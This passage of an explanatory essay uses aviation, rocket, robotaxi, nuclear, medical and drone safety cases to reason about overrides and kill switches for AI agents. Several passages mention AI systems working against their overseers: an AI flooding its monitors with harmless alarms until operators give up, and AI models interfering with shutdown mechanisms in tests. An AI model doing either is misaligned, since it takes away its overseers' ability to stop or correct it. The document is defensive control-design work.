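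### The rescue of 2016 and the count of saves

In the Arizona rescue, Auto GCAS acted at about 9,000 feet, although the instructor had been calling for a recovery since 12,500 feet. It waited longer than an alert pilot would have, which is the purpose of the 1.5-second criterion. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder than the system was pulling. Air Combat Command counted this as the system's fourth save.

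The latest dated official count appears to be from November 2022. Cremedas reports that Auto GCAS had by then saved 11 F-16s and that the Air Force Safety Center also credited software with saving three F-22s, for a total of 15 people saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which matches that total when the three F-22 pilots are added. Lockheed Martin's undated page lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

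The F-22 cases are disputed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin regards only the 2020 incident in Alaska as a definite save. To count a save, investigators must judge what the pilot would have done without the system, and a successful override removes the best evidence of that.

The F-16 count gives a rough estimate of how rare these emergencies are. Air Combat Command had put the system on more than 600 F-16s by 2016. If 600 aircraft each flew about 230 hours a year, 11 saves in eight years is about one per 100,000 flying hours, the same rate as in the invented example. None of these counts includes false activations, so we can't use them to calculate what share of activations was genuine.

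Testing gives better evidence about the recovery itself. Before the system entered service, it performed 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests were representative, a failure rate above about 0.2% is unlikely. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. This forecast has to account for equipment faults and unusual flights as well as the quality of the manoeuvre.

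The military has kept extending the system to more aircraft. It entered service on the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two more types.

### When nothing pulled the aircraft up

In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, a laboratory specialist says Auto GCAS has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 versions that had it. An accident in South Korea on 6 May 2023 shows a remaining gap. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the F-16 lost part of its electrical power in cloud about 11 seconds after take-off. The main attitude display kept moving but showed a false horizon, with no warning of a fault. The standby display disagreed with it, and the pilot could not tell which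 way was up. He came out of the cloud too low to recover and ejected 710 feet above the ground.

The aircraft had Auto GCAS, but the system did not act because it had registered a failure and the navigation unit was offline. This followed the developers' first requirement, since acting without a horizon reference could have made things worse. But the electrical fault that disoriented the pilot also disabled his protection, so the system was unavailable in the kind of emergency it was built for.

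Another F-16 from the same base crashed in bad weather that December. The Air Force Safety Center's *Air Force releases findings on 2023 Kunsan Air Base F-16C mishap* attributes the crash to a failure of the same kind of navigation unit. Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a terrain map, so it probably wouldn't have helped much there either.

A fatal crash in Nevada in 2018 shows how little time a human override may have. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a pilot of the Thunderbirds display team who lost consciousness while diving through a half-loop. He stopped moving the controls about 3,500 feet above the ground, while descending at more than 640 feet per second. At that dive angle, recovery was impossible below 2,300 feet. That left less than two seconds for anyone to notice the problem and get the aircraft to respond. The pilot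 began to pull up about a second before impact, and the safety officer on the ground called "4, recover" just as the aircraft hit.

An automatic system that fired only in the last 1.5 seconds could have acted in time only if it had been ready about half a second after he stopped flying. Firing earlier would have given more margin, but it would also interrupt display pilots in routine practice, because they dive at the ground on purpose.

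### Destroying a rocket that strays

Flight termination has the opposite priorities. An uncrewed rocket has nobody on board to protect, but if it goes off course it could hit a town. Safety officials therefore accept the loss of the rocket to protect people on the ground. Flight termination shuts down the engines or breaks open the propellant tanks with explosives.

The central calculation is the rocket's *instantaneous impact point*, which is where it would land if its thrust stopped now. Before launch, analysts draw limit lines around populated areas, leaving room for debris to scatter. A person or an automated system must end the flight if the impact point crosses a line. Safeguard similarly calculates how far a drone could travel without power.

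The impact point can move much faster than the rocket. Suppose a rocket is 20 kilometres up, climbing at 500 metres per second and moving sideways at 300. If its engines stopped, it would land about 133 seconds later, about 40 kilometres away, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature. Every extra 10 metres per second of sideways speed moves the impact point about 1.3 kilometres farther away.

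The rules also have to cover a loss of tracking data. Analysts calculate how soon a rocket last seen on course could become dangerous. If the impact point is 60 kilometres from a limit line and could approach it at up to 3 kilometres per second, it could reach the line in 20 seconds. Officials have to end the flight within that time if they still have no data, even if nothing else suggests a fault. Traditionally, an officer on the ground applies these rules and sends the command by radio. Many newer rockets carry a computer that applies them automatically, using its own navigation sensors.

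On 25 May 2017, safety officials applied the data-loss rule and ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, a small launcher. The rocket was on course and 224 kilometres up, four minutes after lift-off from New Zealand, when the officials lost usable position data. Rocket Lab's investigation found nothing wrong with the rocket. A contractor had failed to switch on error correction in its ground equipment, which corrupted the data the officials were receiving. Rocket Lab's own equipment had kept receiving good data. The second Electron reached orbit the following January.

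The officials followed a sensible rule, and the false alarm destroyed a test rocket without hurting anyone. A heartbeat monitor that stops an AI when messages cease can fail in the same way. Designers can reduce such false alarms by giving the monitor a second source of data. The rocket test had one, but it did not feed into the decision. Designers should also rehearse with the equipment they will use, because a full test of the data link might have revealed the faulty setting.

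On Starship's first full flight, on 20 April 2023, the override took too long to destroy the vehicle. Leaking propellant caused fires in the booster, and SpaceX lost control of the vehicle, which began to tumble. The on-board termination system detected this and issued the destruct command. SpaceX reported that all the detonators fired as expected, but Elon Musk said the vehicle stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds afterwards. It broke up nearly four minutes after the engines ignited.

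A delay that long can use up a large safety margin. If the rocket in the earlier example kept accelerating sideways at 10 metres per second squared for 40 seconds, its impact point would move by about 45 kilometres. Starship was tumbling, so its thrust did not keep pushing it in one direction. Nobody was hurt. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight in November, and on that flight the system destroyed the upper stage.

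US launch rules call for a termination system with a design reliability of 99.9%, at 95% confidence. To demonstrate this by trials alone, engineers would have to destroy almost 3,000 vehicles in a row without a failure, so they test components and analyse the rest. On Starship, the trigger fired and the detonators worked, but the explosion did not damage the tanks enough.

The corresponding mistake with an AI agent would be to measure how fast the stop command goes out instead of how long the agent's effects continue. An operator may revoke an agent's credentials in a second, while jobs the agent has already queued run for another ten minutes. A useful test would measure the time from the event that should trigger the override to the agent's last action, with workloads as large as the real ones.

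### Rare emergencies and the temptation to switch off

Some overrides almost never face an emergency. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that a system for landing light aircraft in an emergency has only one recorded real-world activation, which succeeded. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since even a system that worked only 20% of the time could succeed on its first use. For rare emergencies, operators have to get most of their evidence from deliberate trials, as the developers of Auto GCAS did with their 1,670 fly-ups.

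AI agents could make the false-alarm problem worse because companies run so many of them. To use invented numbers again, suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 becomes dangerous. A monitor that detects 98% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000 would raise about 1,010 alarms a day, about ten of them genuine. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take 84 hours of staff time a day, or more than ten full shifts. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which makes a pause the default after 30 minutes, a smaller team would have to pause hundreds of harmless agents every day. Managers would then be under pressure to loosen the rule.

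A second check on the flagged sessions could help. If it forwards 98% of the genuine alarms and only 1% of the false ones, staff would see about 20 alarms a day, half of them genuine. Together, the two checks would still detect 96% of dangerous sessions. This works only if the checks don't fail for the same reasons and there is enough time for the second one, which there wasn't in Tempe.

The 1.5-second criterion suggests a way to set the threshold. Researchers could ask experienced people to supervise agents in realistic trials, record when each person steps in, and set the automatic override to act slightly later. Such an override would rarely interrupt work that a competent supervisor would have allowed. But this works only if there is still time to prevent the harm after the supervisor would have acted. Engineers can calculate that time for a diving aircraft, but there may be none when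 an agent is about to delete a database.

Pilots can turn off Auto GCAS, but this arrangement should not carry over unchanged to AI. An F-16 pilot is the primary controller and risks his or her own life by misusing the off switch. If an AI is the primary controller, giving it the switch would defeat the purpose of the override, so the switch has to stay with people the AI cannot direct. Their incentives differ from a pilot's, because a needless stop disrupts their work immediately, while a missed emergency may harm somebody else. An AI that anticipates the override could in principle exploit this by setting off harmless alarms until its operators lose patience.

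Forbidding operators to turn the override off might lead them to find less visible ways around it, such as raising its threshold or moving work to machines that lack it. A safer arrangement would let them suspend it for a stated task and a limited time, after which it switches back on. Each suspension should go into a log that somebody outside the team reads. The log would also make it possible to account for time off when estimating how much protection the override gives. A monitor that detects 98% of emergencies but is off for a fifth of the time catches about 78% of them, and fewer if operators switch it off for the most dangerous jobs.

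## Whether there is a safe state to fall back to

An override that fires at the right moment must still put the machine into a state safer than carrying on. The car on the test track can brake and stay stopped indefinitely. But some machines can't stand still, and a car stopped in a city can become a hazard.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its usual fallback is to climb to a safe height and circle. At 60 metres per second in a 30-degree bank, the circle is about 1.3 kilometres across. The backup controller needs a working engine and flight controls, that much airspace free of hills and other traffic, and a plan for landing before the fuel runs out. Aircraft flying close together also need compatible fallbacks. In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. Neither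 aircraft can stop, so the wingman has to turn, climb or descend early enough to keep that distance.

A spacecraft with its thrusters off continues along its orbit, which is harmless in empty space but not if the orbit leads into a space station. Planners can choose approach paths on which a craft that loses thrust drifts past the station, and a craft in trouble can then coast or retreat to a more distant orbit. It should not cut all its power, because it needs electricity to keep its solar panels facing the Sun and its batteries warm.

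A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints. If someone presses an emergency stop that removes power immediately (category 0), it falls. A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall that toppled without bending could hit anyone within 1.7 metres, and its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second. A real robot would probably crumple, but it could still injure somebody or drop what it was carrying. A category 1 stop would let it crouch or sit before the power goes off, but the balance software has to work for the few seconds this takes. If that software has failed, the robot may fall whatever the operator does, and the remaining protection is to keep people far enough away that it can't fall on them.

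The standards for such machines are unfinished. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to the ISO proposal for the project, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and the standards for industrial robots don't address the risks of robots moving around. In June 2026 the text was a committee draft under consultation. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the project began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also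 found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

Driverless cars usually have several ways of stopping, and their own software chooses among them. The industry calls the resulting stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite the name, the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least risky option.

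Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman who had stopped in the road, and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her. Cruise (2024) later gave regulators a technical analysis that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman is more confident than Exponent that the car could have avoided hitting her, but the events after the impact are not in dispute:

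| Seconds after impact | What happened | What the car's software registered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hit the woman at 18.6 mph | A collision on the car's side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | An anti-lock braking event |
| 1.78 | The car stopped | It had not yet reached an acceptable stopping place |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over, dragging her | A routine stop in the outermost lane was under way |
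| 3.8 | Her body resisted the car's movement | A loss of traction |
| 5.8 | The car was still dragging her | One rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, about 20 feet further on | A degraded state that required a stop |

The software used an object's last tracked position to determine where a collision had occurred. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar (laser) sensors, which could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car and chose the response for a less severe collision, pulling over. If it had detected a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

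The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept it as a place to stop. If either the collision report or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Cruise's designers had removed one possible source of error by having the software treat everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian after a collision. It therefore didn't matter that the car had failed to classify the woman. This design avoided the weakness that had contributed to the Tempe crash. The trigger also worked, since the software detected a collision and the car braked to a halt. But the fallback response still depended on where the car's world model placed her, and that location was wrong.

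A much simpler check ended the dragging. The car compared the rotation of its wheels, and when the left rear wheel stopped matching the others, the software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. The software had no representation of the woman under the car, although her legs were in a side camera's view throughout. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise ranked malfunctions by how well the car could still drive. At the third of five levels, the car would pull over to the side of the road. At the fifth, when it had lost all its main driving functions, it would stop quickly in its lane. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so the car was fit to pull over. But the ranking did not account for the possibility that someone was underneath the car. A car in much worse condition would have done less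 harm, because it would have stopped in its lane.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car, and that it should at least wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging entirely.

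Standing still was also harmful, because the car had stopped with a tyre on the woman's leg. But when rescuers arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed her. A stationary car at least lets people who can look underneath it decide what to do next.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), the recall letter from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warns that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the new software. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company had stopped operating by the time the investigation closed in January 2025, so there is little evidence of how the change would have worked in driverless service.

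### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticized earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. Two years later, Waymo's cars illustrated why a city might object to a car that waits.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5 p.m., there were far more requests than usual and answers took longer. Some cars stayed at the intersections. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped in the middle and other drivers had to swerve around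 them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and later told its cars to pull over and park.

Even a small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute but 25 arrive. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. A queue like this keeps growing until fewer requests arrive or more people answer them.

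In a filing to its state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes waits in ordinary traffic, so it overstates how often the cars caused the stops. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

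The total is a poor measure of the harm, because a single car in the wrong place can do a lot. SFCTA found that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was 40 minutes late, and firefighters met blocked routes on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

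In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. A car should fail that standard if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to release them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car in isolation.

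Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Fewer cars should stop, but they will cross more intersections relying on their own judgment of the scene. After a collision like Cruise's, it would be better for a car to stop than to rely on that judgment.

### What stopping an AI service does to its users

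Stopping an AI model may cause problems for people who depend on its work, even though the model can't fall over like a robot or block a road like a car. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a forced shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and urges organisations to plan for one.

The damage depends on how long the stop lasts and what can replace the service. For example, a hospital group might use an AI to sort 600 patient messages an hour by urgency, when its staff can sort only 100. A ten-minute stop leaves a backlog of about 83 messages. If the AI can handle 900 an hour when it returns, it clears the backlog in 17 minutes while new messages keep arriving. A two-hour stop leaves 1,000 messages, which take more than three hours to clear, and any of them could be urgent.

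A pause suits an alarm that people can check quickly, because it keeps the service's memory and unfinished work. A pause can still cause trouble if an agent is halfway through a change, such as when it has deleted records from one database but not yet written them to another. Engineers can prevent this by grouping changes so that all of them take effect or none do.

If the danger comes from one ability, operators can remove that ability and keep the rest. The hospital's AI could keep sorting messages after losing permission to answer them. This works only if the operators have identified the right ability. If they haven't, and patients can't wait, the operators can hand the work to an earlier version of the model or to staff. But the earlier version may have the same fault, and the staff must be able to handle everything that arrives at once, which Waymo's remote assistants could not.

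Termination is the better choice when harm is ongoing and fast, when nobody knows which part of the system to trust, or when a paused program might resume by itself. Termination doesn't reverse what an agent has already done.

### Choosing when every response does some harm

Operators who insist on a harmless stop may never find one. Safety officials who destroy a rocket accept a certain loss to avoid a worse one, and the same reasoning applies to cars and AI services. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *D* the disruption a response causes in any case, and *H* the further harm if the danger is real, then

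expected loss = *D* + *pH*.

The best response has the lowest total. The figures in the examples that follow are invented.

Suppose a car has just hit something. Waiting for remote staff does 1 unit of harm by blocking traffic, and moving with a person underneath does 1,000. Waiting is then better whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.1%. The car's estimate of that chance is unreliable, since Cruise's software had placed the woman beside the car. Designers could instead use a fixed figure from past crashes. NHTSA counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, and at least one ended with a person under the car. The sample is tiny, but one in five is 200 times the threshold. A rule that keeps the car still after it hits a pedestrian therefore doesn't need the car to interpret the collision correctly.

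At a dark traffic signal, whether a car should wait for confirmation or cross without it depends on how long the answer takes. Suppose crossing without confirmation carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a crash that would do 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 units. If a waiting car does 0.02 units of harm a minute by holding up other traffic, waiting is better only if an answer comes within five minutes. In a gridlocked city where each blocked minute does ten times as much harm, the limit is 30 seconds. A car could therefore wait at first and move to the kerb when the limit runs out, provided it hasn't touched anything.

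An AI service offers more options. Here its operators have received an alarm that may be false:

| Response | *D* | *H* | Expected loss if *p* = 1% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 | **10** | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Limit the service | 10 | 300 | 13 | **40** | 100 | 190 |
| Hand over to an older system | 40 | 150 | 41.5 | 55 | **85** | 130 |
| Terminate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** |

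Each response is best at one of the four probabilities, but a pause that reveals whether the alarm is genuine can have a lower expected loss than any of them. Suppose a half-hour pause causes a loss of 15 units. The operators can then terminate the service if the alarm is genuine and resume it if not, for an expected loss of 15 + 100*p*. That is the lowest expected loss for any probability between 2.5% and 85%. But if users can't do without the service for half an hour and the pause causes a loss of 90 units, pausing is never the best choice.

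One objection is that nobody knows these numbers during an emergency, and that people can adjust them to justify whatever they prefer. Operators should therefore agree on the numbers beforehand, with some of the people who would suffer from a stop or from a failure to stop. Rough estimates are enough. In the table, termination is the best of the four responses at any probability above 40%, so operators don't need to know whether the true figure is 60% or 90%.

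The options also have to exist before the alarm. Suppose the service directs ambulances, a sudden stop would cause a loss of 400 units, and nobody has built a way to pause the service, limit it or hand it over. The operators can then only carry on, at an expected loss of 1,000*p*, or terminate. If *p* is 45%, carrying on has an expected loss of 450, so they should terminate, even though the alarm is probably false and the stop is certain to delay ambulances. If the older system from the table were ready to take over, the expected loss would be about 108 instead of 400.

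## Whether the channel stays independent of the system it overrides

A safe fallback is no help if the fault that makes it necessary also disables the override. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables both the main system and the protection meant to be independent of it. The electrical fault in the F-16 over South Korea was an example because it both gave the pilot a false horizon and disabled Auto GCAS.

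Suppose a primary controller and its override each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. But suppose 5% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability of a joint failure is then

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶,

which is 5 in a million, or about 500 times worse. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, the shared causes. A third system exposed to the same causes would therefore add almost nothing. Making both systems ten times more reliable would reduce joint failures only tenfold, instead of a hundredfold. To get within a factor of two of the independent rate, designers would have to cut the shared portion from 5% to 0.01%.

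### Why tests can't establish independence

Bloomfield and Rushby saw no way to show that two perception systems fail independently, and they call it naive to multiply failure rates like these. To show with 95% confidence that two systems fail together no more than once in 100 million demands, engineers would need about 300 million trials without a joint failure. At one trial a minute, this would take about 570 years. Showing that the joint failure rate is no more than 5 in a million would still take 600,000 trials, or about 14 months, and the trials would have to include the conditions that make both systems fail.

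Bloomfield and Rushby also see no strong reason to expect independence. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret, so systems built by different teams can fail in the same ones. They ask whether any training data would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as in the Cruise accident. Engineers seem to keep finding new cases like this, however many they collect.

*Diversity* means building two systems in different ways so that they share fewer weaknesses. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) concludes that diversity probably adds more to a system's safety than to engineers' confidence in the system.

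Nuclear plants use diversity without relying on it for their safety guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches the edge of a safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the limitation system fails. Engineers build all three carefully, but only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety requirement. The limitation system makes expensive, disruptive shutdowns rarer.

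To use invented figures, suppose a plant approaches its limits ten times a year and the limitation system handles nine of those cases. The shutdown system then has to act once a year instead of ten times. If it fails once in 10,000 demands, a dangerous failure happens once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000. The real gain may be smaller, because a situation that the limitation system cannot handle may also be unusually hard for the shutdown system.

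Since tests reveal so little about shared causes, engineers learn about many of them from accidents.

### One computer moved the turntable and checked it

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that it could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment, because a filter on the turntable absorbed most of the beam. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the stronger beam could reach the patient unfiltered.

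The Therac-20, which preceded the Therac-25, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to Therac-25 deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences.

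In the Therac-25, the trigger failed. The computer that positioned the turntable also checked its position, so one software error could cause both the wrong position and a false confirmation. The machine's radiation detectors should have revealed the overdose, but the unspread beam was too intense for them, and they showed a low dose. The operators relied on the computer's display. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and reported that it had delivered no dose, so the operator pressed the proceed key, and did this four times in all. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

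AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty position switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. After modifying the switch mechanism, it claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner suggest that this figure may have come from multiplying the switch's failure rate by those of the other interlocks, a step Bloomfield and Rushby warn against. AECL's original safety analysis had also left out programming errors.

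In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a turntable sensor independent of the computer. AECL didn't install one at the time, and four of the six overdoses happened after the recommendation. AECL's 1987 corrective plan included the sensor and a hardware circuit that cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson finds that software still often replaces hardware backups and often controls those that remain.

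### Two breakers with the same worn latch

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had kept its hardware protection, but the protection failed twice in four days. The current that held the reactor's control rods out of the core passed through two breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods and stop the reactor.

On 22 February 1983, the water level in a steam generator fell too low during start-up. The protection system correctly signalled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Because the manual shutdown worked, nobody noticed that the automatic one had failed. On 25 February both breakers failed again, and 25 seconds passed before the operators intervened.

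The trigger had worked, and the rods fell once the current stopped. The failure was in the path, where a small latch inside each breaker stuck. The automatic signal cut the current to a coil, which should have released the latch. Like the closed loop of an emergency stop, this design protects against a broken wire but not a stuck latch. The manual control cut the same current and also energised another coil, the shunt trip, which opened the breaker by a different mechanism.

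The NRC's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983) attributes the failures mainly to wear, which poor lubrication and improper maintenance had accelerated. The plant had no preventive maintenance programme for the breakers. Staff cleaned and lubricated the latches after a similar failure in the plant's other reactor that January, but they didn't follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. The work also got no quality review, because the work orders described the breakers as unrelated to safety. Both breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they failed together. They weren't independent of each other, because they shared an identical part and the same poor maintenance.

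The NRC later quantified this dependence. In its model, the first breaker has a 0.15% chance of failing, and if it fails, the second has a 19% chance of failing too. Both would therefore fail about once in 3,500 demands, compared with about once in 440,000 if the breakers were independent. The NRC estimated that the two events together carried a 0.46% chance of damaging the core, assuming that operators fail to shut a reactor down by hand one time in ten.

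According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency then required, among other changes, that the automatic signal operate the shunt trip as well at plants of this design. The agency's task force also proposed a separate shutdown system of a different kind. In an NRC meeting record, W. Kerr asks how this would fix a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. The objection has some force, since a crew that neglects one mechanism may neglect another. But the shunt trip worked both times at Salem under the same management, so diversity can help even when maintenance is bad.

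### A kill switch that could fail unnoticed

On 4 July 2019, a 95-kilogram racing drone stopped responding to its pilot about a minute into a display at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes how a colleague beside the pilot tried the kill switch without effect. The drone's software held the last throttle setting whenever it lost the pilot's signal, so the drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When the battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, injuring nobody.

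The pilot had noticed the problem and called for a stop immediately, so the failure was in the path that should have carried out the stop. The kill switch looked independent because it had its own battery, receiver and radio frequency, but its receiver was in the same box as the flight controller, on poorly made circuit boards that nobody had tested for vibration. The day before, that box had been in another drone when it landed hard, and the team moved it to the accident drone without a detailed inspection. Vibration or damage from that landing could have affected both systems, and radio interference could have blocked both signals. A shared cause is therefore plausible, but the AAIB could not establish what happened, partly because the drone carried no flight recorder.

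The design also allowed the kill switch to fail without anyone knowing. The switch's relay supplied power to the flight controller unless the switch opened it. Alauda, the company that built and flew the drone, chose this wiring so that a faulty kill switch wouldn't bring the drone down. The radio link worked in only one direction, so the operator's laptop couldn't show whether the drone was still receiving. The switch had worked on the ground before take-off, but the team hadn't checked its radio coverage of the display area, only that of the flight controls.

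The AAIB concluded that it would have been safer to wire the kill switch so that its failure brought the drone down, because the drone would then have fallen inside the area that organisers had cleared. It also favoured activating the kill switch automatically when the pilot's signal was lost. Alauda had told the regulator that the drone had "a huge level of built-in technical redundancy". The AAIB replied that the two systems were segregated but not redundant, because neither could replace the other.

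### Triton's attack on a safety system

In 2017, attackers installed malware now known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the computers that ran the plant and were meant to shut it down if, for example, the pressure rose too high. FireEye, a security company that responded to the incident, reported that the attackers had gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. A key switch on the controllers could have blocked changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

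The Triton malware targeted the trigger, the controllers that decide when to shut the plant down. A reprogrammed controller could ignore a dangerous reading or shut the plant down for no reason, and it isn't certain which the attackers wanted. In August 2017, some of the controllers shut the plant down after the program code on their redundant processors failed a consistency check. The shutdown led to the investigation that uncovered the malware.

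The safety system shared network access with the plant's other computers, so an intruder who had reached those computers could also reach the workstation and, from there, the safety controllers. Redundant processors protect against broken hardware, but they offer much less protection against someone who controls the workstation, because every processor accepts new programs from it.

### Keeping the override separate

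These cases suggest that an override needs its own power and credentials, in addition to the separate sensors and computers of a strong bypass. Alauda's kill switch had its own battery, but if that battery had died, the drone would have kept flying. Designers also need to look for links between components that appear separate. Two computers in different buildings can still receive the same faulty software update. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when one update to a security product disabled millions of Windows machines. Operators can reduce this risk by updating the override and the main system at different times. They should also use separate administrator accounts, so that one stolen password doesn't give access to both.

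The main system can send readings to the override, but it should not be able to change the override's program, thresholds or logs. This rule matters more when the main system is an AI with a reason to avoid shutdown. AI models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests. A physical key can enforce the rule if staff remove the key after each authorised change, but somebody then has to visit the equipment for every legitimate update, which may delay urgent repairs.

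Regular *proof tests*, in which staff activate the override on purpose, can reveal faults that otherwise have no symptoms. Each path needs its own test. At Salem, the manual control operated both mechanisms, so the failure of one went unnoticed because the other worked. The NRC therefore required plants to test the two mechanisms independently.

Testing the channels at different times exposes shared faults sooner. Suppose a shared fault disables two override channels once in 100 years on average, and staff test both every January. The fault goes unnoticed for an average of six months, so both channels are disabled 0.5% of the time. If staff test one in January and the other in July, and check the other channel whenever one fails, this falls to 0.25%. Using different teams also makes it less likely that one mistake will disable both channels, as might happen when one crew services both in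 the same month.

Testing more often isn't always better. The NRC said that one possible cause of the wear at Salem was operating the equipment more often than its designers intended. Passing a test also provides limited evidence. The replacement latches worked 35 times in a row before the plant restarted, but this shows with 95% confidence only that they fail less than about 8% of the time.

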